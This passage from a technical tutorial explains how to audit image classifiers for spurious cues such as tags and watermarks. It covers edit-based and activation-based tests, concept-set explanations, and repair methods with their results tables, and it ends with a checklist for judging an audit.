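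A class score can rise without changing the answer, so the auditor should also report the average change in score. Adding a watermark to other objects shows only whether it can produce the answer "carton", so she should also remove it from cartons to see whether the classifier can recognise them without it.

### Editing with an image generator

A generator can change cues that can't be pasted into an image, such as the season or an object's material. The test then assumes that the generator changed only the cue. A program or a VLM usually checks the edits, but some bad ones get through. In *UNMASK*, an audit found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept the correct label. The researchers add that even a good rewrite can't hold every other property fixed.

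An auditor can estimate how much damaged edits matter. Let g be the share of accepted edits that change the classifier's answer, and δ the share that damage the object itself. If the damaged images never change the answer, the rate on good edits is g / (1 − δ), which Alavi uses as an upper limit. If they always change it, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of (g − δ) / (1 − δ). With g = 15% and δ = 10%, the rate on good edits lies between 5.6% and 16.7%. A person therefore has to inspect a random sample of the edits to estimate δ before anyone can interpret the 15%.

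Bad edits can do more harm in repair, when developers train on the edited images. In one of Alavi's simulations with noiseless data, one bad edit among 1,000 training examples reduced worst-group accuracy to 0. This is an extreme case, and ordinary regularisation, which discourages large weights, restored some tolerance of bad edits.

### Removing a direction inside the network

An auditor can also leave the image alone and remove the cue's concept vector from the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version for language models, in which Elazar and colleagues found the direction of a feature with a linear probe, removed it and measured the change in performance. If v has length 1, the simplest removal is

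a′ = a − (a · v) v.

This assumes that v represents only the cue, and that a network with no activity along v behaves as if the cue were absent. Neither is guaranteed. In the earlier invented example, X-rays with a tag had average activations of (5, 4), those without had (1, 1), and v was (0.8, 0.6). Removing v from (5, 4) gives (−0.12, 0.16), which is unlike an untagged X-ray. If the arthritis score were 2a₁ + a₂, it would fall from 14 to −0.08, although an average untagged X-ray scores 3. The test would overstate the tag's effect by more than a quarter. Setting the activity along v to 1.4, its average in untagged images, gives (1, 1) and the correct score of 3.

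Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, used three removal methods, one of which first rewrites the activations as a short sum of concepts. For VGG19, an older network, this rewriting often changed the answer even when they removed nothing. An auditor should therefore run the procedure once without removing anything, and once with a random direction of the same strength.

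### A cue that has spread through the network

The place and depth of an internal test also matter. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on an image with a cue and on a matched image without it. At one layer, they took the activations at the cue's location in the first run and replaced them with those from the second. They then let the network finish and calculated

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

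Suppose the class score is 8 with the cue and 4 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 4.5, W is 0.88, so the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If replacement at a late layer gives 7.8, W is only 0.05.

W fell to a low value and stayed there in 86% to 93% of the image-cue pairs from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a data set of cars with two planted cues. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations.

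The paper's subtitle, about classifiers that keep using cues after their removal, is easy to misread. The cues are removed inside a network that has already processed them, and a network can't use a cue that was never in its input. Part of the result also follows from the design of such networks. A standard vision transformer computes its answer from a separate summary of the image, so replacing the patches after they last pass information to that summary can't change the answer, whatever the network relied on.

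The finding is still useful for an audit. If the engineer replaced the activations at the tag's position in a late layer and saw no change, she might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the tag. She should repeat the test at several depths and compare the results with removing the tag from the X-ray.

### Sets of concepts that are enough for the answer

Removing one cue at a time can miss a network's reliance on a spurious cue. If either a narrow joint or a tag is enough for the network to make a prediction, removing only the tag from an X-ray with both won't change that prediction.

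Canizales and colleagues deal with this by testing sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that keeps the answer the same when all other concepts on the list are removed. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the answer. For the X-ray with both signs, {narrow joint} and {tag} are separate abductive explanations and {narrow joint, tag} is the contrastive one, so the tag now appears in both kinds.

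With n concepts there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the researchers limit the search and assume that restoring a concept never changes the network's original answer to a different one. That assumption can fail for a cue that counts against the class, such as water behind a landbird. The search can return hundreds or thousands of explanations for each image, but ten or fewer were enough to cover all the images in most of the cases studied.

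Some of the results are plausible shortcuts, such as "harbour" for ships, but others are strange. For satellite images of annual crops, two of the most common explanations for CLIP's answers were "fairy" and "coal". CLIP may rely on something odd in these images, or the vectors made from those words may not represent what the words mean.

### Repair as a further test

Suppose the engineer retrains her network to ignore tags. If it then does better on X-rays where the tag doesn't match the disease, and a similar repair aimed at an unrelated cue doesn't help, she has further evidence that the network relied on the tag. She also has to repeat the original test, because a retrained network can improve and still rely heavily on the cue. In the skin-lesion study, a coloured patch still made the retrained classifier miss 59.9% of the malignant lesions.

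In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) repaired a knee network much like hers. In their training data, 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones had a tag, so the tag suggested health. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose the training images on which the network is most confident, since shortcuts tend to produce confident answers. Of the chosen images, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample.
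2. Make a heatmap for each one and divide it into seven regions.
3. Give a VLM, the critic, the image, the regions and an expert's short description of the class. It writes an assessment of each region, and a second model, the judge, turns this into a yes or no.
4. Train the network further with a penalty for being sensitive to the rejected regions.

The next table shows the results with three models as critic and judge. Verdict accuracy is the share of the regions they rejected that contained part of a tag.

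| Critic and judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 |

Gains were larger when the verdicts were better, which supports the idea that the tag was the problem, though the ranges for the two stronger models overlap. Balancing the groups by discarding images raised worst-group accuracy even more but reduced overall accuracy. All three VLMs are now old, so judging marks as obvious as a tag is unlikely to be the main difficulty today. Scanner noise would be, because it occupies no region that a critic could reject.

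Wang and Lu also used their analysis to develop a repair method, Evidence Reset, which replaces the activations at the cue's location before the cue's influence has spread too far. They compared it with other repairs by worst-group accuracy, averaged over two kinds of network.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Retraining the final layer | 89.8% | 66.2% |
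| Group-robust training | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Editing the cue out of the image | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Evidence Reset did best, but it needs a map of the cue's location for every image, even after training. It therefore suits cues that an auditor has already found and can locate automatically.

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) combines finding, correcting and retesting in a loop. An auditor finds a spurious cue by clustering heatmaps or inspecting concepts, labels some images that contain it, and fits a concept vector that helps locate it in others. After correcting the network, the auditor tests it on images with the cue added and measures how much the cue still contributes to its predictions. The loop ends when the search finds no more cues, so the network may still rely on one the search can't detect, such as scanner noise.

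### A repair guided by a word list

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, train the classifier further without looking for the spurious cue. A language model lists concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and an image model marks where they appear. The training rewards the classifier for relying on the marked regions and penalises it for relying on anything else. The training used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

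ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Across four networks, accuracy on it rose by an average of 7.3 points for the 500 classes used in training and 8.0 points for the rest. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed. The gain on classes not used in training suggests that the networks learned something general about which parts of an image to use.

The words may contribute less than the paper's title implies. Training with plain outlines of the whole object raised one vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 16.1% to 24.1%, and training with the concepts instead raised it to 26.1%, so most of the gain came from attending to the object. The paper's other tables give 24.1% and 27.8% for concept-guided training of the same network, so the concepts' 2-point advantage is uncertain.

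This repair depends on the accuracy of its list. If a doctor's description leaves out a real sign of disease, the penalty teaches the network to ignore that sign. If the list includes a spurious cue, the repair makes the network rely on it more. Elisha and colleagues want some context on the list, for instance "water" for "duck", which may help in ordinary photographs but would reinforce the spurious cue in Waterbirds. And if a cue lies on top of a listed part, as the watermark does on a carton, the marked region contains both and the training can't separate them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found that the regions behind a shortcut could be entangled with those that matter for the task, depending on the data set and model.

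### When one repair makes another shortcut worse

Li, Evtimov and colleagues, who built ImageNet-W, found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its use of another. They called this a Whac-A-Mole problem. Researchers can study it with UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and an extra object in the scene are correlated with the type of car.

Alavi explains how this can happen in a simple linear model. Each cue adds its strength to the score for the correct answer when it agrees with the class and subtracts it when it conflicts. The model answers correctly if the total score is above 0. The next table uses invented strengths of 2 for the car, 2.5 for the background and 1 for the extra object. A repaired cue counts as 0.

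| Group | Before repair | Object repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Only the background conflicts | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Only the object conflicts | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Both conflict | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Repairing the object makes the second group fail, because the object no longer helps the car outweigh the misleading background. The worst total still improves, from −1.5 to −0.5. Repairing only the background gets every group right, because the car then outweighs the remaining cue. An auditor who can repair only some of the cues should therefore start with the strongest.

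In this model, the accuracy of one group falls even though the classifier's weight on the background never changes. A real network may also learn to use the second cue more, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that it may start using a shortcut that nobody knows about. Group accuracy can't distinguish these cases. The auditor has to test the network before and after the repair by changing each known cue in the images, and then search the repaired network again for unknown shortcuts.

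### A checklist for judging an audit

These questions apply to an audit of any image classifier.

1. Did the list of suspected cues include marks and traces of the equipment, or only what class names and medical signs suggest?
2. Did the auditor change the cue, or only show that it was correlated or decodable?
3. What did the control edit do? A count of changed answers means little without one.
4. How many cues did the auditor test? With 100 unused cues and a 5% significance level, about five will look used by chance. The auditor should correct for this or repeat the positive results on new images.
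5. Did anyone inspect a random sample of the edited images?
6. Did the auditor test cues together as well as separately, in case either of two is enough for the answer?
7. Who decided that the cue was spurious, and does that person know the field?
8. After a repair, did the auditor repeat the test for every known cue and search for new ones?
9. Has the whole procedure worked on planted cues? The trial should include a small mark, a background and a diffuse signal, and the people who run the audit shouldn't know which networks have them.
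10. How often did the procedure raise a false alarm on networks without planted cues?

A procedure's detection rate and false-alarm rate should be considered together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a procedure detects 18 of 20 planted cues and wrongly flags 2 of 20 unused ones. If a classifier uses 10 of 100 suspected cues, the procedure will flag about 9 of those 10 and about 9 of the other 90. About half of the flagged cues will be false alarms, so each flagged cue needs a second test on new images before anyone adds it to the explanation.
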